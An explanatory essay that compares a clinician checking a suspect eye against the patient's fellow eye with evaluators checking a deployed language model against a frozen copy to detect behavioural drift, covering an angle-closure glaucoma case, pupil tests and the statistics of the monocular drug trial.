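# Comparing a deployed AI model with a frozen copy of itself, as clinicians compare a red eye with the other eye

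## How a matched control shows that something has changed

Eye doctors often compare a suspect eye with the patient's other eye, called the fellow eye. Similarly, people who evaluate a language model can save a copy, leave it unchanged, and later ask the copy and the deployed model the same questions. The fellow eye and the saved copy are matched controls, meaning they are as similar as possible to the subject except for the change being judged. If the subject and control differ now but did not differ before, something has probably happened to one of them. Ophthalmology and AI evaluation each have separate evidence for such comparisons, and any parallel between the two is an inference.

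When a patient comes in with one red, aching eye, the clinician looks at the pupil and measures the intraocular pressure (IOP), the fluid pressure inside the eye, in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). Some causes of a red eye, such as a sudden blockage of the eye's drainage, alter both pupil and pressure. High pressure is also a major risk factor for glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. But healthy people vary in both measures, so the clinician wants to know what this patient's pupil and pressure would be today if nothing were wrong with the eye.

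An evaluator who suspects that a language model has changed since its release is looking for behavioural drift, a change over time in how the model tends to answer or act that goes beyond its ordinary variation. Even an unchanged model can answer the same question differently twice, because it produces text piece by piece, and software usually draws each piece at random from probabilities determined by the model's weights, the billions of numbers set in training. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, gives reasons to expect drift. Providers update models under unchanged names. Businesses also fine-tune models, training them further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which can alter behaviour on unrelated tasks. Kaplan points out that asking the model does not help, because the same altered weights produce its description of itself.

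### Three standards of comparison

The most convenient standard is a population norm. Medical laboratories build one by taking a single sample from each of more than 120 people and keeping the range that holds the middle 95% of healthy results (Coskun 2024, *Diagnosis Based on Population Data versus Personalized Data*), so one healthy person in twenty falls outside it. A bigger problem is that each person's values fluctuate around a personal set point, and set points differ. A result can therefore be normal for the population and abnormal for the individual, or the reverse, as *The Future of Tumor Markers* warns about cancer tests. Models pose the same problem. If comparable models refuse about 90% of harmful requests, one that refuses 90% looks typical, even if it refused 99% in the spring.

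Comparing an individual with their own past record avoids this problem. Personal set points can stay stable for decades, according to *A Parametric Empirical Bayes Approach to Personalized Reference Intervals*, though establishing a fully personal range typically takes at least five samples. For a model, the equivalent is a historical baseline of stored answers or scores from an earlier date.

An old record is an unreliable baseline because other things have changed since it was made. *Inter-eye correlation analysis of 24-h IOPs and glaucoma progression* reports that glaucoma patients' eye pressure varied within 24 hours by about 7 mmHg in right eyes and 5 mmHg in left eyes. A clinician who compares this afternoon's reading with one from a morning last year may therefore mistake a time-of-day difference for a change in the eye. Evaluators run a similar risk with the judge, a separate AI model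 that scores the answers, because a newer judge can shift the scores of a model that hasn't changed.

A matched control measured at the same time removes much of that uncertainty. The clinician measures the other eye minutes later, with the same instrument, in the same patient. This comparison misses any change that affects both eyes equally.

Suppose one patient has a pressure of 24 mmHg in the right eye and 14 in the left, and another has 24 and 23. A norm for single eyes gives the same result for both right eyes. Medical Algorithms' *Model of Davanger et al for the Probability of Glaucoma*, a table read off a graph in an older Norwegian study, puts the probability of glaucoma at about 15% for a reading of 24, whatever the pressure in the other eye. But the gap between the eyes is 10 mmHg in the first patient and 1 in the second. The American Academy of Ophthalmology's *IOP Asymmetry* describes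 a comparison of 326 newly diagnosed glaucoma patients with 326 people without apparent glaucoma, matched by age, sex and race. A gap of 3 mmHg went with a 6% probability of glaucoma, and a gap of more than 6 mmHg, like the first patient's, with 57%.

Sending the patient with 24 and 23 home on that basis would be a mistake, because both pressures are high and only comparing them with the norm shows this. George Spaeth, who led the research, reported in EyeWorld's *IOP asymmetry is important in glaucoma* that 17% of glaucoma subjects had a gap above 6 mmHg, so 83% did not. An old record of 15 in each eye would show that both pressures had risen, but not whether the cause was disease, a medicine or the time of day. Comparison with the fellow eye therefore supplements the other standards but doesn't replace them.

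### Why two eyes agree, and how closely

Both eyes begin as one patch of tissue in the embryo's forebrain, the "eye field", which splits into left and right (Cameron, Megaw and colleagues, 2017, *Lateral thinking*). They also share genes and surroundings. *Statistical Analyses of Correlated Eye Data* (Ying, 2020) reports a correlation of 0.90 between the two eyes' refractive errors (the strength of lens each eye needs), where 1 would mean that one eye's value exactly predicted the other's.

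The layer of nerve fibres at the back of the eye, which glaucoma thins, shows how much a matched control helps. Cameron and colleagues cite a study in which this layer was 80 to 116 micrometres thick in healthy people, while a healthy person's two eyes differed by 2.7 micrometres on average and rarely by more than 8.5. If the layer in one eye thinned from 110 to 90 micrometres, it would still be well within the population range, but the loss would be obvious when compared with an unchanged fellow eye at 110.

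Pressure matches less closely between the two eyes. *Ocular tension* (1985) compared the eyes of 13,000 presumably healthy people over 40 and found a mean difference of 0.12 mmHg. Differences in opposite directions cancel in that mean, so it doesn't show how closely each person's eyes match. For a single patient, the spread is what matters. *Retinal Vasculometry Associations With Glaucoma* found a mean difference of 0.0 mmHg among 3,408 unaffected people, with a standard deviation of 2.3. If those differences follow a bell curve, about one healthy person in five has a gap of 3 mmHg or more, which *Ocular tension* treats as grounds for suspicion, while a gap of 10 mmHg is more than four standard deviations from the mean.

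There is a simple rule for when the fellow eye is the sharper standard. Let σ be the standard deviation of a reading across healthy people and r the correlation between their two eyes. The difference between one eye and the population average has a standard deviation of σ. The difference between one eye and its fellow, if both eyes vary equally across people, has a standard deviation of

σ√(2(1 − r)).

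The standard deviation of the difference between two healthy eyes is smaller than σ, the standard deviation for a single eye, whenever the correlation r between the eyes is above 0.5. In a Ghanaian clinical cohort, *A longitudinal analysis of myopia progression and its predictors* found that intraocular pressure in the two eyes had a correlation of 0.76 at the first visit and 0.88 at follow-up. At those correlations, the standard deviation of the difference would be about 0.7σ and 0.5σ.

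Pairing also helps detect differences across a group of patients. Ying compared the refractive error of diseased eyes with that of their fellow eyes in 355 patients and found an average difference of 0.15 dioptres, the unit of lens strength. A test that treated the eyes as unrelated gave a p-value of 0.09, above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. A paired test on the same data gave 0.026.

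Cameron and colleagues insist that a person's two eyes always differ somewhat and that the useful question is when they are "importantly different". Cui and Zhang (2025), in *Interocular symmetry and asymmetry in ocular health and disease*, say that small differences come from genes, environment and ageing, while larger ones can be early signs of disease.

### The frozen copy

A frozen copy is a saved set of a model's weights that can still be run and that nobody alters after saving. When it is saved, its weights are identical to the deployed model's. If both are run the same way at that point, their outputs differ only because sampling is random, and an evaluator can average out that difference by asking more questions. A patient's two eyes are never identical, and measuring them repeatedly doesn't remove the differences between them.

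The copy is also an unusual control by clinical standards because it stays as it was on the day it was saved, while a patient's two eyes age together. Evaluators can test the model's earlier state with today's questions and today's judge, but clinicians cannot examine a patient's eye as it used to be.

*RADE* (2026) offers a simple measure of how far two successive versions of a system have moved apart:

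D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here x is a request and gₜ(x) is the type of outcome that version t chooses, such as answering, abstaining or passing the request on. D is the share of requests for which the versions choose different types of outcome, and an evaluator could also compute it for a deployed model and its frozen copy. A value above zero doesn't necessarily mean a failure, since an update may improve the model's choices. D doesn't measure changes in an answer's content if the type of outcome stays the same.

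Because of sampling, two runs of one unchanged model can disagree, and D will then be above zero even without drift. Kaplan's remedy is a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model to see how much apparent drift is noise. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measures this ordinary variation by repeating prompts twenty or thirty times on two models, at temperature settings (which control randomness) of 0 and 0.7.

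Outside users rarely have the weights of a commercial model. The closest they usually get to a frozen copy is a pinned version, a dated or fixed model name that the provider says will keep pointing to the same weights. They have to trust the provider that the weights haven't changed.

### Three places where a deployed model can change

Users interact with the served model, which consists of the weights, the system prompt (standing instructions from the operator), the filters, and the software and hardware that deliver the answers. Its behaviour can change if someone alters the weights, by an update or by fine-tuning, or alters the serving system around them. It can also change with the context, meaning the conversation so far and any documents or notes that the model reads before it answers. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) lists prompt changes, safety patches, added tools and retrieved documents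 among the things to monitor, and warns that behaviour may shift while the public model name stays the same.

Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, went through a change of the second kind in April 2026. Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt to make answers shorter, found that it hurt code quality in combination with other prompt changes, and withdrew it four days later. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the weights stayed the same throughout. The kinds of change can overlap. Willison (2026) points to another fault from the same period, in which the software kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from a session. The fault was in the serving system, but it acted by changing the context.

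If an evaluator runs the frozen copy on a separate machine with an empty context, it may differ from the served model in its weights, its system prompt and software, and its conversation, so the evaluator can't tell which of these caused a gap between the two. If the copy runs behind the same system prompt and software, with the same conversation loaded, a gap larger than chance points to the weights.

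### Four conditions for a fair comparison

Medicine has written rules for using one part of the body as the control for another. Pandis, Chung and colleagues (2017), in *CONSORT 2010 statement*, set out how researchers should report trials that give different treatments to two sites on the same person, a design most common in ophthalmology, dentistry and dermatology. Put generally enough to cover models as well, their requirements suggest four conditions:

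1. The pair was alike before the change.
2. Outside disturbances reach both alike.
3. The change does not reach the control.
4. The control is itself sound.

For the two sites to be comparable, Pandis and colleagues ask that the disease be at a similar stage in both. An eye whose pressure has always been 4 mmHg higher than the other's will look changed when it isn't. A frozen copy matches the deployed model when it is saved, but it may still be the wrong control for a particular question. A model fine-tuned on harmful material differs from its frozen copy in both the amount and the content of its training. To isolate the effect of the harmful content, an evaluator needs a matched benign fine-tune, which is a copy given the same amount and kind of further training on harmless content. Kaplan makes this kind of comparison with harmful and correct medical advice.

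Subtracting the control's reading from the subject's removes any influence that moves both together. For eyes, time of day is at least partly such an influence. The 24-hour pressure study found that patients with wide swings in one eye tended to have wide swings in the other (r = 0.65), although this correlation concerns the size of the swings, not their timing. For models, the judge's biases can affect both sets of answers. Kaplan argues that these biases cancel as long as they are the same for both sets, unless the change in behaviour falls entirely within the judge's blind spots.

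The third condition fails when there is crossover, an effect of the treatment or change that reaches the control. Pandis and colleagues call it a "carry across effect" and warn that it tends to dilute the apparent effect of treatment. It can be unexpected. Mollan, Homer and colleagues, in *One Eye or Two*, cite a trial of gene therapy for an inherited form of vision loss in which an injection into one eye was followed by better sight in both. The model in use doesn't affect saved weights, so crossover between models has to come through something they share. If a provider changes the serving software for both the current model and the frozen copy, the effect cancels out of the comparison. This helps an evaluator who is asking about the weights, because the software change is then a common disturbance. For an evaluator who is asking whether the service has got worse, the change is crossover,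 and the comparison would miss any decline it caused.

The control must also be sound. A fellow eye with an old injury is a poor guide to what the suspect eye should look like. Pandis and colleagues want entry criteria for each site as well as for each patient, and one trial they cite as an example excluded people with any other disease in the eye. A frozen copy can be unsound too, if the fault was already in the weights when the copy was saved. The copy and the deployed model will then agree, which shows only that the weights have probably not drifted since.

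## The red eye: comparing pupils and pressures at one visit

Most red eyes are harmless, but a few need treatment within hours. *Diagnosis and Management of the Acute Red Eye* (Mahmood and Narang, 2008) includes a comparison of the pupils in the basic examination of any red eye. Comparing the redness of the two eyes also helps identify the cause. Allergy usually reddens both eyes equally. Viral conjunctivitis, an infection of the membrane over the white of the eye, tends to begin in one eye and reach the other a few days later, because patients transfer it on their hands. Bacterial infection usually spreads to the other eye within 48 hours. An infected patient's other eye is therefore a reliable control for only a few days.

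Acute angle closure is one of the urgent causes of a red eye. Fluid suddenly stops draining from the eye, and the rising pressure can permanently damage the optic nerve. The review *Acute angle closure glaucoma* (2019) advises doctors to rule it out in every patient who has a suddenly red eye with a dilated pupil, dull pain and headache.

### One patient's two eyes

*Staged surgical management of an acute angle-closure crisis* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 61-year-old woman who came to hospital with a headache and seven hours of pain, redness and blurred vision in her right eye. Her left eye had no symptoms. The doctors measured the pressure in both eyes and inspected each eye's angle, the corner between the iris and the cornea where fluid leaves the eye.

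| At the first examination | Right eye | Left eye |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | Pain, redness, blurred vision | None |
| Sight on the letter chart, without glasses | 20/25 | 20/25 |
| IOP | 32 mmHg | 16 mmHg |
| Pupil | Mid-dilated, slow to react to light | No description |
| Cornea | Mildly swollen | No description |
| Depth of the space between cornea and lens | 1.24 mm | 2.27 mm |
| Iris touching the drainage tissue | In all four quarters of the angle | In all four quarters of the angle |

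The right eye's pressure of 32 mmHg is well above 21, the usual upper limit of normal, so a clinician could have identified it as abnormal from the population norm alone. The left eye's 16 mmHg gives an estimate of what the right eye's pressure would have been that day without the attack. By that estimate, the attack raised the pressure by about 16 mmHg, which is about seven times the standard deviation of the difference between healthy people's two eyes (2.3 mmHg). The normal left eye also makes some other explanations unlikely, because a patient who holds her breath during the measurement, or whose pressure has always been high, would usually have high readings in both eyes.

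Both eyes scored 20/25 on the letter chart, slightly below the standard 20/20, although the woman complained of blurred vision in only one. A doctor who compared only these scores would have missed the attack.

The angle was informative because it looked alike in both eyes. Doctors call angle closure primary when it comes from the eye's own anatomy, and secondary when another disease causes it. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology's *Primary Angle Closure PPP* (2016), a guideline the Academy has since revised, the anatomy behind primary closure tends to affect both eyes. A wide-open angle in the other eye therefore suggests a secondary cause, such as inflammation, a tumour or a displaced lens. In this patient the iris touched the drainage tissue all the way round in both eyes, which fitted primary closure.

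The fellow eye can also provide information that doctors can't get from the affected eye. Long-sighted eyes are more prone to angle closure, but doctors may have to postpone testing whether the affected eye is long-sighted. The American Academy of Ophthalmology suggests testing the fellow eye instead, or checking the patient's glasses. A swollen cornea can also block the view of the affected eye's angle, which makes the fellow eye's angle more valuable as evidence.

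The pressure in the woman's eye reached 58 mmHg four hours after she arrived, despite eye drops. Two infusions of mannitol, a drug that draws water out of the eye, didn't control the pressure, and the swollen cornea and shallow chamber made laser treatment unsafe. About 15 hours after her arrival, surgeons cut a small hole in the outer part of the iris, and the pressure fell to 11 mmHg.

### From a blocked pupil to a fixed one

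The right eye's pupil, cornea and pressure were all abnormal because of one chain of events:

1. The ciliary body, a ring of tissue behind the iris, produces a clear fluid called aqueous humour. This fluid flows through the pupil to the front of the eye and drains through a sieve-like tissue in the angle, the trabecular meshwork.
2. To reach the pupil, the fluid has to pass between the back of the iris and the front of the lens. If the lens is thick or sits far forward, that passage is tight and resists the flow. Ophthalmologists call this resistance pupillary block, and EyeWiki's *Primary vs. Secondary Angle Closure Glaucoma* attributes most primary angle closure glaucoma to it.
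3. Fluid builds up behind the iris, and the higher pressure there bows the iris forward.
4. In an eye whose angle is already narrow, the bowed iris presses against the meshwork and covers the drain. The ciliary body keeps producing fluid, so pressure rises throughout the eye.
5. The pressure makes the cornea swell, which blurs vision and can put coloured haloes around lights.
6. The pressure also starves the sphincter of blood. The sphincter is the ring of muscle that narrows the pupil in bright light, and without enough blood it can't do so. The pupil stays partly open and reacts slowly or not at all.

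The last step helps explain why drops can fail. Pilocarpine, one of the drugs the woman received, makes the sphincter contract, which can pull the iris away from the angle. The American Academy of Ophthalmology warns that such drugs often don't work when the pressure is very high, because the muscle lacks blood. A hole in the iris gives the fluid a route to the front of the eye that bypasses the pupil, so it doesn't depend on the muscle.

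Yin and colleagues saw fluid flow through the hole during the operation, and the space in front of the lens deepened from 1.24 to 1.60 mm. They take this as evidence that pupillary block was an important part of the attack. But the space was still much shallower than the left eye's 2.27 mm, because the thick lens remained. Three days later the surgeons replaced the lens with an artificial one, and at six months the depth was 4.36 mm.

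### Which pupil is the abnormal one

Unequal pupils, or anisocoria, are common in healthy people. In dim light, about one healthy person in five has pupils that differ by 0.4 mm or more. Harmless anisocoria rarely exceeds 1 mm and can vary from day to day. A half-millimetre difference is therefore weak evidence of disease, but a 2 mm difference in someone with one painful red eye is strong evidence. Small differences in pressure between the two eyes are similarly common in healthy people.

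If the right pupil is larger than the left, the right one may be failing to narrow or the left one may be failing to widen, and the size of the difference doesn't show which. Examiners can usually tell by comparing the pupils in bright light and in the dark. The sphincter muscle narrows the pupil in the light, the dilator muscle widens it in the dark, and different nerves control them. The sizes below are invented to show the patterns.

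| Condition | Bright light: right, left | Dark: right, left | Abnormal pupil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless inequality | 3.5 mm, 3.0 mm | 6.5 mm, 6.0 mm | Neither |
| Weak sphincter in the right eye | 5.5 mm, 3.0 mm | 6.5 mm, 6.0 mm | Right |
| Weak dilator in the left eye | 3.2 mm, 3.0 mm | 6.0 mm, 4.5 mm | Left |
| Right pupil fixed halfway | 5.0 mm, 3.0 mm | 5.0 mm, 6.0 mm | Right |

When the inequality is harmless, both pupils change by the same amount and the gap stays at about half a millimetre. A gap that grows in bright light points to a larger pupil that isn't narrowing properly, while one that grows in the dark points to a smaller pupil that isn't widening. In every abnormal row, the faulty pupil changes less than the other.

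The bottom row shows the pattern expected when acute angle closure has stopped the pupil from moving at all. The affected pupil is larger than the healthy one in bright light and smaller in the dark. At some brightness in between, the healthy pupil would also measure 5 mm, and an examiner who looked only at that brightness would see two equal pupils.

Darkness poses some risk to these patients because their pupils widen, which can crowd the angle. The American Academy of Ophthalmology shows scans of one eye whose angle was barely open in the light and closed in the dark.

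### The swinging-flashlight test

Comparing the pupils in light and in darkness tests the muscles that move them. It doesn't test whether each eye sends a normal light signal to the brain, because damage to one optic nerve doesn't make the pupils unequal. The brain combines the signals from both eyes and sends nearly the same command to both pupils, so a light shone into either eye narrows both.

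The swinging-flashlight test uses this shared response. In a dim room, the examiner shines a bright light into one eye for a few seconds, swings it quickly to the other, and then back. If both optic nerves work equally well, the pupils stay about equally narrow whichever eye is lit. If the right nerve is damaged, both pupils narrow when the light is on the left eye and widen when it moves to the right, because the brain receives a weaker signal. This widening is called a relative afferent pupillary defect, where "afferent" refers to the signal travelling from the eye to the brain.

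If the affected pupil can't move, the examiner can still compare the two optic nerves by watching only the other eye's pupil while shining a light into each eye in turn. The American Academy of Ophthalmology notes that a relative afferent pupillary defect can appear in angle closure because of unequal optic nerve damage or the raised pressure itself.

A simple model shows why the defect is relative. Let a and b be the fractions of a normal light signal that the right and left eyes send to the brain. For a light of brightness L, the brain receives aL when the light is on the right eye and bL when it is on the left. The pupils change size during the swing only if a and b differ. To measure the difference, the examiner can hold darker and darker filters in front of the healthier left eye until the swing no longer has any effect. If that filter lets through a fraction f of the light, then

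fb = a, so f = a/b.

Suppose the right nerve carries half its normal signal and the left nerve is healthy. A filter that halves the light balances them. If both nerves carry half the normal signal, a/b is 1, just as in a healthy person, and no filter is needed. Both pupils may react weakly, but equally, so the examiner sees no relative defect. To detect the damage, the examiner has to compare each eye's reaction with healthy people's, or test the nerves in another way.

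Comparing pressures has the same weakness when both eyes have an attack at once, but this is uncommon. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology, 90% of acute attacks affect only one eye. *Acute glaucoma* (Ingram and Ennis, 1983) reports simultaneous attacks in 3 of 75 patients in a series from an English hospital. *Seventeen-Year Clinical Analysis of Acute Primary Angle-Closure Glaucoma* (Tanaka, Terao and colleagues, 2026) reports 229 affected eyes among 210 patients, so about one patient in eleven had attacks in both eyes, though not necessarily at the same time.

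A medicine can trigger acute angle-closure glaucoma in both eyes at once, since many drugs reach both eyes through the blood. *Bilateral Simultaneous Acute Angle‐Closure Glaucoma Following Over‐the‐Counter Cold Medication* (Vivarelli, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case. When both eyes are affected, the doctor has to compare them with the population norm instead of with each other.

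### Whether the fellow eye is a sound control

The fellow eye is a good guide to how much sight a patient lost in an attack. Doctors seldom know how well a patient saw just before an attack, so Ingram and Ennis used the fellow eye as a substitute. They compared the best sight each eye reached after treatment in 62 patients who had preventive surgery on the unaffected eye.

Older patients ended up with worse sight in both the attacked eye and the other eye, and the gap between the two did not grow with age. These patients probably had poorer sight to begin with, rather than suffering more harm from the attack. Comparing the eyes removed the effect of age and left a fairly steady loss, which Ingram and Ennis attributed mainly to the attack. This conclusion depends on each patient's eyes having once seen about equally well and on the preventive surgery having done little harm.

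The fellow eye is a much poorer standard for judging whether the anatomy is normal. Li, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Differences between fellow eyes of acute and chronic primary angle closure (glaucoma)*, examined the fellow eyes of 47 patients who had had an attack in one eye. The average pressure in these fellow eyes was 16 mmHg, the same as in the Suzhou woman's left eye. Yet 39 were angle-closure suspects, meaning that the iris touched the meshwork but had not yet raised the pressure or scarred the angle. The other eight already had angle closure. The study shows that a normal pressure doesn't rule out narrow angles, but it can't show how common they are because it included only fellow eyes that had them.

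Researchers need to compare fellow eyes with other people's eyes to find out whether they are unusual. The Ophthalmologist's *Fellow Eyes Reveal Angle Closure Clues* (2026) describes one such study from Nanchang University in China. The 42 fellow eyes of patients with acute attacks had pressures below 21 mmHg and no sign of nerve damage, but they had shallower front chambers and narrower angles than 22 healthy eyes.

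The same kind of fellow eye can look roomy beside an eye in an acute attack. Wang, Wang and Wang (2020), in *Exploring the Occurrence Mechanisms of Acute Primary Angle Closure*, used ultrasound to compare the attacked and fellow eyes of 131 patients. The gap between the iris and the cornea, measured half a millimetre from a fixed landmark in the angle, averaged 0.02 mm in the attacked eyes and 0.11 mm in the fellow eyes. Average eyeball length was the same in both groups, 22.38 mm, but the lens sat slightly further forward in the attacked eyes. Sihota (2011), in *An Indian perspective on primary angle closure and glaucoma*, reports that lens position was the only difference between the two eyes in an earlier set of measurements.

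Wang and colleagues conclude, more disputably, that pupillary block is not the main cause of acute attacks. Block bows the iris forward, but the iris bowed less in the attacked eyes (0.21 mm) than in the fellow eyes (0.32 mm). They point instead to features such as a lens or ciliary body that sits too far forward.

The researchers scanned the attacked eyes after the attack had begun. An attack can change the shape of the iris, so some of the differences may be results of the attack. Li and colleagues studied fellow eyes partly for this reason, as a guide to what the attacked eyes looked like beforehand.

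The other reason is that comparing two eyes hides any cause they share. Wang and colleagues suggest that both eyes may have pupillary block, with the other features triggering an attack in one of them. If so, the block could be necessary for the attack without differing between the eyes, just as comparing two copies of a model wouldn't reveal a fault present in both. The Suzhou case fits this explanation, since relieving the block was enough to end the attack.

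### What happens to the fellow eye

If both eyes share the dangerous anatomy, the fellow eye should often have an attack of its own. Citing R. F. Lowe's 1962 analysis of 200 cases, Sihota reports that 50% of fellow eyes went on to an acute attack if they had no iridotomy, a small hole made in the iris by surgery or laser. The American Academy of Ophthalmology, which cites several other studies as well, says that about half of fellow eyes can have an attack within five years. Li and colleagues give a wider range, 40% to 80% over five to ten years. The exact figure is uncertain, and Lowe's patients were treated more than sixty years ago, but all these estimates are high.

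They are far higher than the risk for people who have narrow angles and have never had an attack. The Zhongshan Angle-closure Prevention trial in China, described in *Contemporary Approach to Narrow Angles*, followed 889 such people for six years. Each person had laser iridotomy in one randomly chosen eye, and the other eye served as the control. Angle closure, including milder forms as well as acute attacks, developed in 36 of the untreated eyes (4.1%) and 19 of the treated ones (2.1%).

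The studies differ too much in date and population for an exact comparison, but the gap between 4% and about 50% is very large. An attack in one eye is therefore strong evidence that the other is at risk, even if its pressure is normal. The American Academy of Ophthalmology recommends a prompt preventive iridotomy in the other eye if its angle is narrow, since an attack there can follow within days.

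Iridotomy doesn't remove all the shared risk. Fea (2018) followed patients for an average of nearly six years after an acute attack and found that 30 of 57 fellow eyes (53%) developed chronic angle closure despite prompt preventive iridotomy. This figure is for slow closure in treated eyes, whereas Lowe's "half" refers to sudden attacks in untreated ones. Sihota cites a more encouraging Indian study, in which 22% of fellow eyes showed signs of closure after iridotomy and none developed lasting high pressure within five years.

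In the Suzhou case, the doctors also replaced the left eye's lens, six days after the emergency operation on the right eye, although the left eye had no symptoms and a pressure of 16 mmHg. During this second operation they found that the fibres holding the lens were weak, which the earlier examination had not revealed. Comparing the two pressures had correctly identified the right eye as the one in crisis, but it gave no reason to treat the left. The anatomy that put the woman at risk was present in both eyes, so the doctors found that reason by examining the left eye's angle and comparing it with what is normal in other people.

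## The one-eye drug trial: subtracting the change in the untreated eye

The doctors in Suzhou compared a patient's two eyes at a single visit. Glaucoma specialists also compare how two eyes change between visits, to find out whether a drug works. The usual first treatment for slowly developing glaucoma is an eye drop that lowers the pressure in the eye. If a patient's pressure is 24 mmHg before treatment and 18 a month later, the medicine may have lowered it, or it may just have been lower that day.

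The one-eye trial, also called a monocular or uniocular trial, is meant to separate these explanations. The doctor measures both eyes, prescribes the drop for one of them (usually the one with the higher pressure), and measures both again four to six weeks later. The change in the untreated eye estimates how much the treated eye would have changed anyway, so the doctor subtracts it from the change in the treated eye. According to Healio (2011), the method appeals partly because it needs no extra pressure measurements. If the drop seems to work, the patient starts using it in both eyes.

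In *The Monocular Trial*, Chaudhary (2008) describes a patient with a pressure of 24 mmHg in both eyes who starts using a drop in the left eye. At the next visit, the left eye measures 16 and the right 22. Pressure fell by 8 mmHg in the treated eye and 2 in the untreated eye, so the estimated effect of the drug is a reduction of 6 mmHg. In a second example, pressure rises from 24 to 26 in the treated eye and from 24 to 32 in the untreated eye. Subtraction again gives a benefit of 6 mmHg, but Chaudhary expects doctors to hesitate to call this a success because the pressure they wanted to lower has risen.

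### Three assumptions

The American Academy of Ophthalmology's 2005 glaucoma guideline recommended the one-eye trial. By then some specialists wanted to abandon it, and a review from the American Academy of Ophthalmology examines the three assumptions behind it:

1. The drug lowers the pressure by a similar amount in both eyes.
2. Everything else that affects the pressure affects both eyes similarly.
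3. Treating one eye doesn't change the pressure in the other.

Good evidence supports the first assumption. In 2005 Realini and Vickers looked back at 43 patients who had started drops in both eyes at the same time. The pressure fell by 5.0 mmHg in the right eyes and 4.3 in the left, and the correlation between the two falls was 0.84. Bhorade, Wilson and colleagues (2010), in *The utility of the monocular trial*, found a correlation of 0.81 among 206 people in the Ocular Hypertension Treatment Study, a large American trial in people with high eye pressure. Both correlations probably overstate how similar the drug's effects are in the two eyes, because doctors measured both eyes at the same visits and any fluctuation the eyes share also raises the correlation.

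Specialists disagree about the second assumption. Tony Realini, an ophthalmologist at West Virginia University and the trial's best-known critic, sets out his case in Glaucoma Today. In 2002 he and two colleagues examined the records of 38 glaucoma patients and 42 healthy people over at least five visits with no change in treatment. They called a fluctuation asymmetric if one eye's pressure changed by at least 3 mmHg relative to the other's and by at least 15% from its starting value. This happened at about one in six of the glaucoma patients' visits. The asymmetric fluctuations averaged 4 mmHg, which is enough to hide a drug's effect or to look like one.

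Dinn, Zimmerman and colleagues (2007), in *Concordance of Diurnal Intraocular Pressure between Fellow Eyes in Primary Open-Angle Glaucoma*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They used six readings over about a day from each of 93 glaucoma patients. The pressures in the two eyes followed roughly parallel curves, and their changes were within 3 mmHg of each other 78% to 95% of the time, depending on the interval.

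The two results are closer than their conclusions suggest. Eyes that agree to within 3 mmHg 78% to 95% of the time differ by more than that 5% to 22% of the time, a range that includes Realini's one in six (17%). The definitions and time spans differ, but both groups seem to have found a similar amount of disagreement between eyes. The groups disagree about whether a doctor can tolerate that amount when deciding about one patient.

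The third assumption is false for at least one common class of drug, the beta-blockers, whose effects on the untreated eye come up below.

### Why the first eye was a poor guide to the second

Realini's best-known evidence against the trial is a 2004 study of 52 patients who had used a drop in one eye and later started it in the other. He and his colleagues compared the fall in pressure in the first eye with the later fall in the second. The correlation was 0.13, so the first eye's response was almost useless for predicting the second's. The American Academy of Ophthalmology review notes that the study was small and retrospective. The review also reports a correlation of 0.48 from unpublished data on 590 participants in the Ocular Hypertension Treatment Study who used beta-blockers.

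| Study | Patients | Timing of treatment | Correlation between the two eyes' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realini and colleagues, 2004 | 52 | One eye, then the other | 0.13 |
| Ocular Hypertension Treatment Study, beta-blockers | 590 | One eye, then the other | 0.48 |
| Realini and Vickers, 2005 | 43 | Both eyes together | 0.84 |
| Bhorade and colleagues, 2010 | 206 | One eye first, but compared over the same visits | 0.81 |

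Realini attributes the contrast to timing. Eyes measured over the same period are subject to the same influences on pressure, but if doctors treat one eye in March and the other in May, each eye's response includes pressure fluctuations from a different period.

A simple model shows how much difference this can make. Suppose the drug lowers the pressure equally in a patient's two eyes, but by different amounts in different patients, with variance V. Each measured response also includes a chance fluctuation with variance s², and the fluctuations in the two periods are unrelated. The correlation between the first eye's response and the second's is then

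V / (V + s²).

A correlation of 0.13 would mean that the chance variance was nearly seven times the variance in the drug's true effect, and a correlation of 0.48 that the two were about equal. So the correlation can be low even if the drug works equally well in both of a patient's eyes.

The figure of 0.13 also doesn't show whether subtraction helps, because Realini and his colleagues compared the falls in pressure without adjusting for the untreated eye. As Bhorade points out in *The monocular trial controversy*, few studies have examined the classic version of the trial, which includes that adjustment.

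### When subtraction helps

The rule for single readings also holds for changes between visits: comparing the eyes improves precision only if the correlation is above 1/2. Let s² be the variance of each eye's change without treatment, and r the correlation between the two changes. The treated eye alone gives an estimate of the drug's effect with an error variance of s². Subtracting the untreated eye's change removes the fluctuation that the eyes share, but it brings in the fluctuation that belongs to the untreated eye alone. The variance becomes

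s² + s² − 2rs² = 2s²(1 − r).

Subtraction reduces the error variance to 0.4s² at r = 0.8 but increases it to 1.6s² at r = 0.2. The same arithmetic applies when evaluators subtract one model's scores from another's.

In this formula, r is the correlation between changes in pressure, which can be much lower than the correlation between the pressures themselves. *Variability of Intraocular Pressure Measurements in Observation Participants* (2009) covers 810 untreated people in the Ocular Hypertension Treatment Study. The correlation was 0.62 between one eye's pressures at consecutive visits and 0.72 between the two eyes' pressures at the same visit. Lee, Hwang and Kim (2012), in *The Efficacy of a Monocular Drug Trial in Normal-Tension Glaucoma*, take the higher correlation between eyes as a sign that the other eye is a better control than the same eye's earlier reading.

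That doesn't follow, because some people have higher pressure than others in both eyes at every visit. These lasting differences raise the correlation of 0.72 between the eyes but don't affect changes between visits. If 62% of the variance in readings is lasting, the other 38% varies from visit to visit. The lasting part can account for at most 0.62 of the 0.72, so at least 0.10 must come from shared fluctuations. The correlation between the eyes' changes is therefore at least 0.10/0.38, or about 0.26. It could be much higher, but we can't tell from these two figures whether it exceeds 1/2.

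Bhorade and colleagues tested subtraction more directly. Their 206 participants started a prostaglandin, now the usual first-choice glaucoma drop, in one eye. To compare the trial's result with a better measure of the drug's true effect, the researchers took the difference between the treated eye's average pressure at up to three visits before treatment and its average at up to three visits on treatment. These averages left out the two visits used for the trial, according to Glaucoma Today's *The Literature*.

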